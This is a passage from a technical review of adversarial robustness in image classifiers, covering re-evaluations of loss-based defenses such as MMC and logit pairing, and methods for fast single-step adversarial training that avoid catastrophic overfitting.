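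The theorem describes where the features of the training images lie, but it doesn't limit how far they move when the pixels change. On CIFAR-10, the features of an image exactly at its class centre must move 7.5 to reach the boundary with another class. An attack budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 in pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A network can therefore have perfectly compact classes and still be easy to fool if it magnifies such a change by a factor of 4.3 toward that boundary.

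### The proposers' own tests

Pang and colleagues adapted the attack loss because an attack on cross-entropy might not suit their networks. Their untargeted attack maximised the distance from the true class's centre, and their targeted attack minimised the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with a PGD step size of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

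| Attack | Cross-entropy, budget 8 | MMC, budget 8 | Cross-entropy, budget 16 | MMC, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 10 steps | ≤ 1% | 48.7% | ≤ 1% | 36.1% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 3.7% | 36.0% | 2.9% | 25.2% |
| Targeted, 50 steps | ≤ 1% | 26.6% | ≤ 1% | 13.4% |
| Untargeted, 50 steps | 3.6% | 24.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |

Clean accuracy was almost the same for the two losses, 92.9% and 92.7%. Pang and colleagues repeated the attacks from several random starts and found that accuracy was about the same after 100 or 200 steps as after 50. A deeper network, ResNet-110, had 31.4% accuracy under the untargeted 50-step attack at a budget of 8. Pang and colleagues concluded that MMC gives reliable robustness even under strong adaptive attacks.

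Some of their own figures should have raised doubts. At a budget of 16, the MMC network had 13.4% accuracy under the 50-step targeted attack and 17.5% under the untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed adversarial versions of at least 4.1% of the images.

Its objective has the same flaw as squared error on the codeword networks. If an image's features move from μ(y) to 2μ(y), the loss rises from 0 to 50, even though the prediction becomes more secure. The loss is only 28 at the point halfway to a rival class's centre, where the prediction is about to change.

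Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates slopes without using the network's gradients. Accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as they raised the number of samples averaged at each step from 128 to 4,096 and then 8,192. These results approached PGD's, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. But both attacks maximised the same distance, so their agreement is little evidence that the distance was a good objective.

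The paper contains a better attack objective, the loss for the true centre minus the loss for the nearest rival's centre, but Pang and colleagues used it only in the original Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. The average change needed to fool the network, in ℓ2 distance, was 0.17 for MMC, 0.07 for cross-entropy, and 0.63 for cross-entropy trained on attacked pictures. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.17 would move each pixel value by about 0.003, a tenth of the 8/255 budget. Real changes are not spread evenly, so this doesn't establish MMC's accuracy at that budget. By average ℓ2 distance, though, MMC was much closer to no defense than to adversarial training.

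### Two re-tests of MMC

Tramèr and colleagues chose MMC to represent the many defenses that replace cross-entropy, expecting it to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier defense. Whenever a defense changes the training loss, their first hypothesis is that attacks that maximize standard cross-entropy will optimize it poorly on the new network.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap wide enough to cause underflow. (These values fit squared distances, since an image exactly on its own class centre has a squared distance of 222 to each of the others, although the paper writes the distances unsquared.) They then divided the logits by a large constant, a method that had broken an older defense with similar logits. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

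The arrangement of the centres may partly explain why the division helped so little. Dividing by a very large constant makes all ten probabilities nearly equal, so the gradient of cross-entropy pushes the features towards the other nine centres at once. Because the centres are symmetrical around zero, these pushes combine into one push through the origin. Features that start at their own centre must move a distance of 10 along that route before the classes tie, compared with 7.5 on the direct route to one other centre.

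Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to the centre of each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with perturbations of up to 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues wrongly state that Pang and colleagues, who proposed MMC, had not analysed adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues had already tested MMC against the targeted objective that later broke it, and accuracy was 26.6% after 50 steps. Each of their attacks aimed at a single target, whereas an image survives the re-test only if it resists all nine targets. Tramèr and colleagues don't give the number of steps for their attack, so a longer search may also have contributed to its success.

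Croce and Hein tested two released MMC networks, both listed in their tables as "Pang et al., 2020". The first is the ResNet-110 trained on clean images, which has a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Pang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% under their adapted attack. Croce and Hein measured 89.48% under 100 steps of APGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted version of the DLR attack. The adapted attack had therefore overestimated the network's robustness, but by much less than the cross-entropy attack did.

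Croce and Hein reduced this network's accuracy to 1.88% or less with ordinary PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, at all three step sizes they tried. Tramèr and colleagues had left it as an exercise for readers to find out whether breaking the network required an attack designed around its class centres, and this result shows that it didn't.

The second network is a ResNet-32 that combines MMC with adversarial training. The re-test reduced its robust accuracy from the reported 55.0% to 43.48%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 57.07%, so the choice of attack loss again accounted for most of the drop. Pang and colleagues had measured 53.9% for a network trained the same way with cross-entropy, 1.1 points below MMC. Croce and Hein did not attack that network, so their result can't show whether any of MMC's advantage was real.

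Pang and colleagues claimed a much larger advantage for MMC at a budget of 16 than at 8. In networks trained against targeted attacks, MMC kept 45.1% accuracy at 16 and cross-entropy kept 16.0%. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 lowered the MMC network's accuracy by only 8.4 points, compared with 31.8 for the cross-entropy network. The small drop could mean that the MMC network was unusually robust, or that the attack failed to find adversarial images that existed. Croce and Hein tested only the budget of 8.

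Before publishing their study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to all the teams that had proposed them. All but one acknowledged that the attacks were effective. The remaining team did not respond and is not named in the paper.

### Prototype conformity and radial-basis features

Aamir Mustafa and colleagues proposed the prototype conformity loss in 2019. Like MMC, it draws each image's features towards the centre of its class, but it also pushes them away from the other centres and acts on several layers of the network. They took the greater success of iterative attacks over single-step ones as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. They reported 32.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Croce and Hein reduced the released ResNet-110's accuracy to 0.28%.

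Here the step size mattered more than the attack loss. With 100 steps and five restarts, PGD on cross-entropy left 17.04% accuracy when each step was a tenth of the budget, 13.79% when it was a quarter, and 4.39% when it was twice the budget. The Carlini–Wagner loss gave nearly the same accuracies of 18.27%, 14.75% and 4.42%. A step of twice the budget moves a pixel to the edge of its allowed range from any starting point, so the attack jumps between corners of the cube of allowed perturbations. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search, and suspect that defenses on which the large step works best have loss surfaces unsuited to ordinary gradient attacks. On most other networks, the large step was clearly less effective than smaller ones.

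The last few points of the drop in accuracy came from targeting specific classes and combining attacks. Accuracy was 1.13% under the targeted DLR attack, 0.71% under FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and 0.28% under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

Also in 2019, Saeid Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues changed the features as well as the training. Their network passes its features through radial basis functions, whose outputs depend on the distance to learned points. They reported 64.25% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein retrained the network from the official code instead of attacking the original weights, though they thank Taghanaki among the researchers who supplied code or models and answered questions.

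At every step size, PGD on cross-entropy with five restarts left the network with 20% to 21% accuracy, while PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Square Attack also reduced it to 0.00%, so an attacker who could see only the network's output scores would have broken this defense completely.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced three related penalties in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The one in the title, ALP, adds a term to adversarial training that compares the logits of a clean picture x with those of its attacked version x′:

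J + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

J is the usual adversarial training loss, computed on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label, but its loss doesn't push their outputs to be more alike than those of two different images of the same class. ALP also pushes the outputs for x and x′ closer together. It resembles TRADES but compares logits instead of probabilities.

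Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two randomly chosen clean pictures, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it only to learn how much of the benefit came from the penalty itself. To their surprise, it gave high measured robustness on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They suspected that small logits were the reason, so they tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. Neither method requires computing attacks during training. But a network can cut the squared penalty to a quarter by halving all its logits, without changing any prediction.

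The boldest claim was that ALP raised ImageNet accuracy from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9%, under targeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16 and at most 10 steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, published four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in Kannan and colleagues' evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Under Engstrom and colleagues' own version of PGD, with up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the wrong class chosen for the attack. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack needed more steps than on an undefended network, but accuracy fell to roughly zero on both.

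Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP). The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the image. They also criticised ALP's training objective because it keeps a separate loss on clean images, whereas min-max training fits the weights only to attacked ones. Its training attacks were targeted, so each aimed for a particular wrong class instead of searching for the worst perturbation overall.

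In private correspondence, the researchers who proposed the defense acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased networks, which they were still investigating. The re-test therefore refutes the robustness of the released network, but only indirectly refutes the 27.9% figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined all three penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks for clean pairing or squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, they compared three versions of PGD on cross-entropy:

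| Network | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the standard settings for MNIST. Forty steps of 2.55 can move a pixel by at most 102 on the 0-to-255 scale, but the cube is 153 wide, so a pixel that starts near one side can't reach the other. The last column requires up to two million gradients per picture, 50,000 times as many as the first. For some pictures, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

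A single run of SPSA left 44.8% accuracy with clean pairing and 54.1% with squeezing, so it would not have been conclusive. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16, the stronger PGD attack reduced accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7% with squeezing and from 2.8% to 0% with clean pairing.

ALP did better than the two related methods that require less computation. The next table gives accuracy under the strongest attack Mosbach and colleagues used on each dataset. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the attacks on it were targeted.

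| Dataset and budget | Half of pictures attacked | Half attacked, with ALP | All attacked | All attacked, with ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 76.5 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16 | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

ALP raised accuracy on all three datasets when half the training images were attacked, the mix its proposers recommended, but made no useful difference when all of them were. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the differences on MNIST could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gains of 3.2 and 4.1 points on the other two datasets. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gain is real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface. They also attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet and released, and its accuracy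 fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6%.

### Wrong objectives and short searches

A re-test usually changes the attack loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts together. Croce and Hein also ran a more controlled comparison that used 100 steps and five restarts for every loss. The ranges below cover three step sizes, from a tenth of the perturbation budget to twice that budget, with and without momentum.

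| Network | Reported | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on Carlini–Wagner | Attack on DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC | 31.4% | 85.7–86.2% | 0.5–1.9% | 0.5–2.1% |
| MMC, adversarial training | 55.0% | 56.0–56.2% | 44.4–45.8% | 44.9–46.4% |
| Prototype conformity | 32.32% | 4.4–17.1% | 4.4–18.4% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Radial-basis features | 64.25% | 20.2–20.6% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the step size twentyfold moved the cross-entropy result for the first MMC network by less than one point, while changing the attack loss moved it by more than 83 points. Pang and colleagues had run into the same problem with their own objective when they increased the number of steps from 50 to 200 and saw no further fall in accuracy. A stable result after many steps means only that the attack can get no further with its current loss, starting point and step size.

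More search broke clean pairing and squeezing, with the attack loss unchanged. It also broke a loss for ensembles that Tianyu Pang and others proposed earlier in 2019, which rewards several networks for disagreeing about which wrong classes are likely. Pang and colleagues reported 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, against an attack with a budget of 0.02 and only 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an adversarially trained network scored lower, at 27.8%, and that BIM lowered accuracy more than PGD did. They took both as signs that the attacks had not converged. Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 0.24% using PGD on plain cross-entropy, with five restarts and 100 steps, each a quarter of the budget.

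Some defenses fail only when the attacker improves both the objective and the search. Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami trained a group of networks to output the bits of a codeword for each class. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and accuracy stayed near 40% even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to a chain of logarithms and exponentials between the networks' raw outputs and the attack loss. When they removed part of the chain and attacked the margin, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts per class, and kept any successful adversarial example found during the attack.

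Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the MMC case that changing the training loss always calls for careful study of the attack loss. They advise choosing an attack loss that is consistent and easy to maximise, then trying more than one way of optimising it, but they do not offer one that works in every case.

### Which defenses get re-tested, and what survived

These failures don't show how often alternative losses fail, because the re-tested defenses were not a random sample. Engstrom and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues each set out to examine one family of methods with striking claims. Researchers looking for a defense to break have good reason to pick one whose claims seem implausibly strong.

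Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, kept only one where several shared an idea, and reported on every defense they had initially selected. Their sample still favours ideas that make good teaching examples. Croce and Hein sampled more widely, but they depended on released networks, usable code and the cooperation of the defenses' proposers, and several researchers did not reply or could not supply a model. Defenses without public code may be better or worse than those in the table. None of the four papers re-tested guided complement entropy or Saito and Roy's codeword networks.

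Losses that train on attacked images held up best. In Croce and Hein's tests, a TRADES network's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%, and that of the cross-entropy network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The adversarially trained MMC network ended at 43.48%, but its architecture is smaller, so it can't be compared directly with either. Some networks that combined training on attacked images with altered labels still dropped by more than 20 points.

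Some version of the ideas behind the broken defenses, such as compact features or paired logits, may still improve robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But the released network for MMC without adversarial training has 0.00% robust accuracy at the budget its proposers chose.

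## Experiments that train on single-step attacks

Single-step adversarial training is popular because it takes less compute than multi-step training. Training on FGSM images takes two forward and two backward passes through the network per batch, one of each for the attack and one of each for the weight update. Training on ten-step PGD images takes eleven of each. But single-step training often produces networks that withstand FGSM and fail completely against PGD. Both kinds of training can use the same network, data and loss, so these experiments show how a gap between accuracy against single-step attacks and accuracy against multi-step attacks arises.

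### From label leaking to catastrophic overfitting

In a second 2016 paper, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio trained ImageNet classifiers on a mix of clean and FGSM pictures. Some of the networks classified the FGSM pictures more accurately than the clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern it adds to a picture depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. The researchers recommended attacks that don't use the true label, such as a step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

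A year later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues described the problem in terms of the min-max objective. When a single gradient step approximates the inner maximum, training can lower the loss by making the linear approximation of the loss so poor that the step no longer finds adversarial images. They called this a degenerate minimum. To avoid it, they computed some of the attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not change.

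In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed that a small change often made FGSM training effective against PGD. They started FGSM from a random point in the cube of allowed perturbations, lengthened the step from ε to 1.25ε, and clipped the result back to the cube. After six minutes of training on CIFAR-10, this gave about 45% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8. Training could still fail through a sudden loss of PGD accuracy, which they named catastrophic overfitting.

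*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracked one such failure batch by batch on CIFAR-10. Early in FGSM training, accuracy under FGSM stayed close to accuracy under PGD. Around batch 3,825 the two visibly diverged, and PGD accuracy fell towards zero while FGSM accuracy rose.

A network trained on single-step attacks can have high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. On PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, training with a random start gave 53.32% accuracy under FGSM and 47.16% under ten-step PGD, both at a budget of 8. Without the random start, the network collapsed and ended with 69.65% under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. The collapsed network also had higher clean accuracy, 83.80% compared with 82.61%, so someone who checked only clean and FGSM accuracy would have preferred it.

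The random start does not reliably prevent collapse. On ResNet-18, random-start training averaged 14.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 20.01. Those figures would result from three runs in which two ended at 0% and one at 42.45%. If so, whether a run collapsed depended only on chance. On CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 ended with 55.02% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD despite the random start.

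### How training bends the loss surface

FGSM training evaluates the loss at only one point per image, a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations. A network can therefore reach a low training loss by classifying that corner correctly, even if it misclassifies points between the original image and the corner.

Suppose the margin along the attack direction is

m(δ) = 0.2 − aδ + bδ²,  with δ between 0 and 1

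and the network starts with a = 1 and b = 0. FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.8. A weight update could flatten the surface by lowering a to 0.1, which raises the margin at δ = 1 to 0.1 and leaves the picture safe everywhere in between. Or it could bend the surface by raising b to 0.9. The margin at δ = 1 is again 0.1, but at δ = 0.56 it is −0.08, and the prediction there is wrong. The FGSM training loss is the same for both networks. PGD training would penalise the bent one, because small steps would find the dip.

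Bending also weakens later attacks, because once the loss surface curves back, FGSM produces images the network already handles well. The training set then no longer contains the harmful ones. Some attacked images even have a lower loss than the clean originals. Teymourian and colleagues use an earlier term for these, abnormal adversarial examples, and argue that training on them distorts the surface further. Most single-step methods don't recover after that.

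Teymourian and colleagues looked for the dip directly by attacking a collapsed network, trained at a budget of 8, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2 and was high again for a step of 6. When they trained networks with larger budgets, the peak in accuracy moved to larger steps. Plots of the loss on CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets all showed a bump near the original picture and a flatter region beyond it in the FGSM direction. Networks trained on clean pictures also had irregular loss surfaces, but without this common pattern.

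### Lost linearity, fixed steps and leaked labels

Researchers agree that the surface bends but disagree about why. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion focused on local linearity, arguing in 2020 that FGSM training works only while the gradient points in roughly the same direction throughout the cube. Later measurements by Teymourian and colleagues fit this explanation. They tracked PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the random start and the gradient at the attacked picture. In the run described above, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the two accuracies separated. Training already computes both gradients, so this warning requires almost no extra computation. The order of events suggests that lost linearity is an early stage of the collapse, but it doesn't show what made the gradients diverge.

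Another explanation for the collapse is that the step length is fixed. Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee proposed testing several points along the FGSM direction and training on a shorter step where that already fools the network. Teymourian and colleagues extend the idea to what they call "epsilon overfitting", in which a network trained on perturbations of a single size learns to resist only that size. To test this, they removed parts of their own training method on PathMNIST. Accuracy under PGD was 45.56% with the full method, 17.23% without the rule that adapts the step length, and 45.35% without the random variation in step size from pixel to pixel. The experiment therefore supports choosing a suitable step length, but gives little support to the claim that variety in step size prevents collapse.

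Step length cannot be the whole explanation, because collapse also occurs when the single step mainly chooses the wrong pixels, which shortening the step doesn't fix. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that may change only a few pixels but may change those by any amount. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a single-step version of such an attack, then measured its accuracy while moving gradually from each clean image to its attacked version. Accuracy was 77.5% on the clean images, fell to 69.1% a fifth of the way along, and rose to 90.4% on the attacked ones. A stronger attack with the same limit of 20 pixels reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

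The remaining explanation is that the attack leaks labels, and the clearest support for it in Teymourian and colleagues' results comes from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A PreActResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM correctly classified 36.61% of clean pictures and 88.21% of FGSM pictures. If the loss surface merely curved back to its original height, accuracy would be about the same on both. Instead, the attack turned wrong predictions into right ones for about half of the test set, which is possible only if the added pattern carries information about the true label.

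*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* tested a related idea by adding a weak, class-dependent pattern to each picture. FGSM training then collapsed in settings where it had been stable on the original pictures. The paper argues that the network needs a strongly curved function to combine these useful but easily altered patterns with more robust features, and that learning to combine them is why linearity is lost.

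### Penalties on curvature

If curvature makes single-step attacks fail, a natural remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalises it. CURE, the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived from their curvature experiments, does this without training on attacked pictures:

CE(x, y) + γ ‖∇ₓL(x + hv) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here v is the FGSM direction scaled to unit length, h is a short distance and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient stays the same over that distance. Computing it takes one extra input gradient, and the weight update takes further computation because it must differentiate through the gradients. In Croce and Hein's re-tests on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with CURE kept about 38.5% accuracy at a budget of 8, about 5.5 points less than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

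Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin and colleagues, uses the linearisation error γ(ε, x) defined earlier, the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation in the cube:

CE(x, y) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ |δ* · ∇ₓL(x)|

δ* is the perturbation at which the search found the largest error. Driving γ to zero makes the loss linear, and the last term limits how steep that linear loss can be. LLR did much better than CURE in the same re-tests, at about 53%, although on a different architecture. But finding δ* takes several gradient steps, so LLR is a less compute-intensive form of multi-step training.

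GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed specifically against catastrophic overfitting, compares directions only:

CE(x_FGSM, y) + λ [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

The vector η is random noise from the cube. Like CURE, GradAlign requires differentiating through gradients. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method. Training took 0.86 hours with random-start FGSM and 3.02 hours with GradAlign. Ten-step PGD, the kind of multi-step training GradAlign was meant to replace, took 2.34 hours and had higher AutoAttack accuracy, at 48.33% against GradAlign's 45.75%. On a much larger WideResNet, GradAlign was slightly faster than PGD, at 20.82 hours against 24.24.

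### Cheaper penalties

ELLE, a 2024 method by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids differentiating through gradients. It picks two random points in the cube and a third on the line between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value that a straight line would predict:

[L((1 − t)u + tv) − (1 − t)L(u) − tL(v)]²

Here u and v are the two random points, and t, between 0 and 1, is the position of the third. In You and Lee's measurements, a version of ELLE took 0.97 hours, a third of GradAlign's time, and reached 43.52% accuracy under AutoAttack.

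The penalty weight is hard to choose. When Teymourian and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 20,000, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.10% to 39.52%. On PathMNIST, accuracy rose from 40.52% at the lowest weight to a peak of 44.21% at 16,000. On wide networks, the penalty sometimes became so large that it overflowed the number format and ruined the run. If each new dataset needs several trial runs, they use up much of the compute that a fast training method saves.

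Nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT) penalises differences, taken over a whole batch, between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, it came within 0.25 points of ten-step PGD training on PreActResNet-18 but was unstable elsewhere. On WideResNet-28, its accuracy was 29.37% under ten-step PGD but only 7.13% under AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD alone would have missed most of that failure, so replacing FGSM with PGD is not enough when testing a network trained on single-step attacks.

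De Palma and colleagues tried a penalty from certified training, which aims to prove robustness. Interval bound propagation passes the full range of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer to obtain an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the cube of allowed images. A network cannot lower that limit just by classifying the image at one corner correctly. Their preferred loss, Exp-IBP, combines this limit with the loss on a single-step attack. Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in common test settings, and in a few of them it matched or beat five-step PGD training. On shallower networks with longer training, training on the interval bound alone beat ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. They also propose ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that needs only one extra evaluation of the network.

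### N-FGSM changes the noise and keeps the loss

N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, leaves cross-entropy unchanged. It draws the initial noise from a cube twice as wide as the one the budget allows, takes a step of ε, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. With a budget of 8, a pixel can end up 24 away from its original value. The extra noise adds no computation, but the network trains on larger perturbations than it is tested on, which complicates comparisons with methods that stay within the budget.

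The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8 from the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues. It also gives their count of forward and backward passes per batch, which leaves out the extra computation needed to differentiate through gradients.

| Training | Passes | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
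| FGSM | 2 + 2 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 + 2 | 42.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 3 + 2 | 42.49% | 43.63% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| NuAT | 4 + 2 | 45.90% | 7.13% | 22.13% | 10.43% |
| ELLE | 3 + 2 | 40.63% | 16.89% | 19.70% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 43.95% | 45.26% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 + 2 | 43.83% | 44.96% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 + 3 | 42.30% | 42.69% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
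| PGD, 10 steps | 11 + 11 | 46.15% | 47.17% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, N-FGSM does at least as well as GradAlign with less computation, and trails ten-step PGD training by 1.1 to 2.2 points. On PathMNIST its accuracy collapses, partly because of the default settings. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 18.84% to 37.08%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84%. Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights for GradAlign on PathMNIST, but none gave more than 8.65%.

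Two-step PGD needs one more forward and one more backward pass than N-FGSM and is less robust on the CIFAR datasets, but it beats every single-step method in the table on PathMNIST. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also higher, at 83.78% on PreActResNet-18 against 79.05% for N-FGSM.

### The quadratic upper bound loss

You and Lee kept the existing single-step attacks and changed the loss used for the weight update. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them never exceeds ½. A second-order expansion around the clean logits z therefore gives an upper bound on the loss at the attacked logits z′:

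QUB = CE(z, y) + (z′ − z) · (p − t) + ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

Here p is the list of clean probabilities and t is the target, 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat picture from the beginning of the report, the attack changed the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3. The three terms are 0.41, 0.42 and 0.24, which add up to 1.07, slightly above the true loss of 1.01.

The bound applies only to the attacked picture that the training attack found, which may not be the worst one in the cube. If FGSM lands on a harmless point, a small QUB does not limit the loss at the harmful points that FGSM missed. The last term may help because it grows whenever the attack changes the logits, even in favour of the true class. It therefore penalizes a network for using the training attack as a clue to the label. QUB resembles TRADES in combining a clean loss with a penalty on changed outputs.

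You and Lee tested the loss mainly at a budget of 8, either throughout training or with a gradual return to ordinary cross-entropy. These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 when QUB applied throughout:

| Attack used in training | ResNet-18, cross-entropy | ResNet-18, QUB | WideResNet-34, cross-entropy | WideResNet-34, QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.34% | 38.48% | 45.18% | 46.65% |
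| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 48.27% | 50.32% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 46.64% | 49.91% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 49.91% | 49.80% | 51.49% |

On the WideResNet, N-FGSM with QUB matched ten-step PGD with cross-entropy and took 5.04 hours instead of 24.24. But QUB also improved PGD training, and when both methods used QUB, PGD was still ahead by 1.6 points on the WideResNet and 2.9 on ResNet-18.

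With random-start FGSM on ResNet-18, QUB lowered AutoAttack accuracy by almost five points and clean accuracy from 84.32% to 71.13%. You and Lee suggest that the loss smoothed the surface around poorly chosen attacks. They saved each network at the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on validation images. This choice is sensible in practice, but it can hide a later collapse, so the table doesn't show whether QUB prevents catastrophic overfitting.

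Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. N-FGSM with cross-entropy has 45.17% AutoAttack accuracy in the main comparison but 48.98% in a comparison of budgets, although the architecture, dataset and budget are the same. This difference is larger than the gain from QUB. On Tiny ImageNet with PreActResNet-18, the QUB results for N-FGSM and ELLE are identical in all five accuracy columns, which is probably a copying error. Within the budget comparison, the gain from QUB consistently shrank as the budget grew. It fell from 2.69 points at a budget of 4 to 0.87 at 16 for N-FGSM, and from 2.06 to 0.70 for PGD. This is expected from a bound that becomes looser as the attack changes the logits more.

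### SORA and the length of the step

SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, also keeps cross-entropy and adapts the length of the single step to the curvature. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, s its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of length α in the direction s. The slope of the loss along s is ‖g‖₁ at the start and s · g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks at

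α* = α / (1 − r),  with r = s · g′ / ‖g‖₁

In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the margin was 0.2 − δ + δ², FGSM overshot to δ = 1. The slope was −1 at the start and 1 at δ = 1, so r is −1 and the formula gives a step of 0.5, where the margin is lowest. If the slope is the same at both points, r is 1 and the attack takes the longest step allowed.

Applying this formula exactly would require an extra gradient for each batch. SORA instead uses a running average of r from earlier batches, replaces α in the numerator with the constant 0.02, and caps the result at twice the budget. For each pixel, it then draws a separate step size between zero and α*. As with N-FGSM, the final perturbation may exceed the budget.

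On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at the cap after the first few batches, so the adaptive rule was hardly active and SORA amounted to a different way of adding noise. This may explain why its results there are so close to N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, the step changed throughout training, and SORA reached 35.54% while N-FGSM collapsed, although ten-step PGD training scored 15 points higher than SORA. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA had 18.56% AutoAttack accuracy and N-FGSM had 15.52%.

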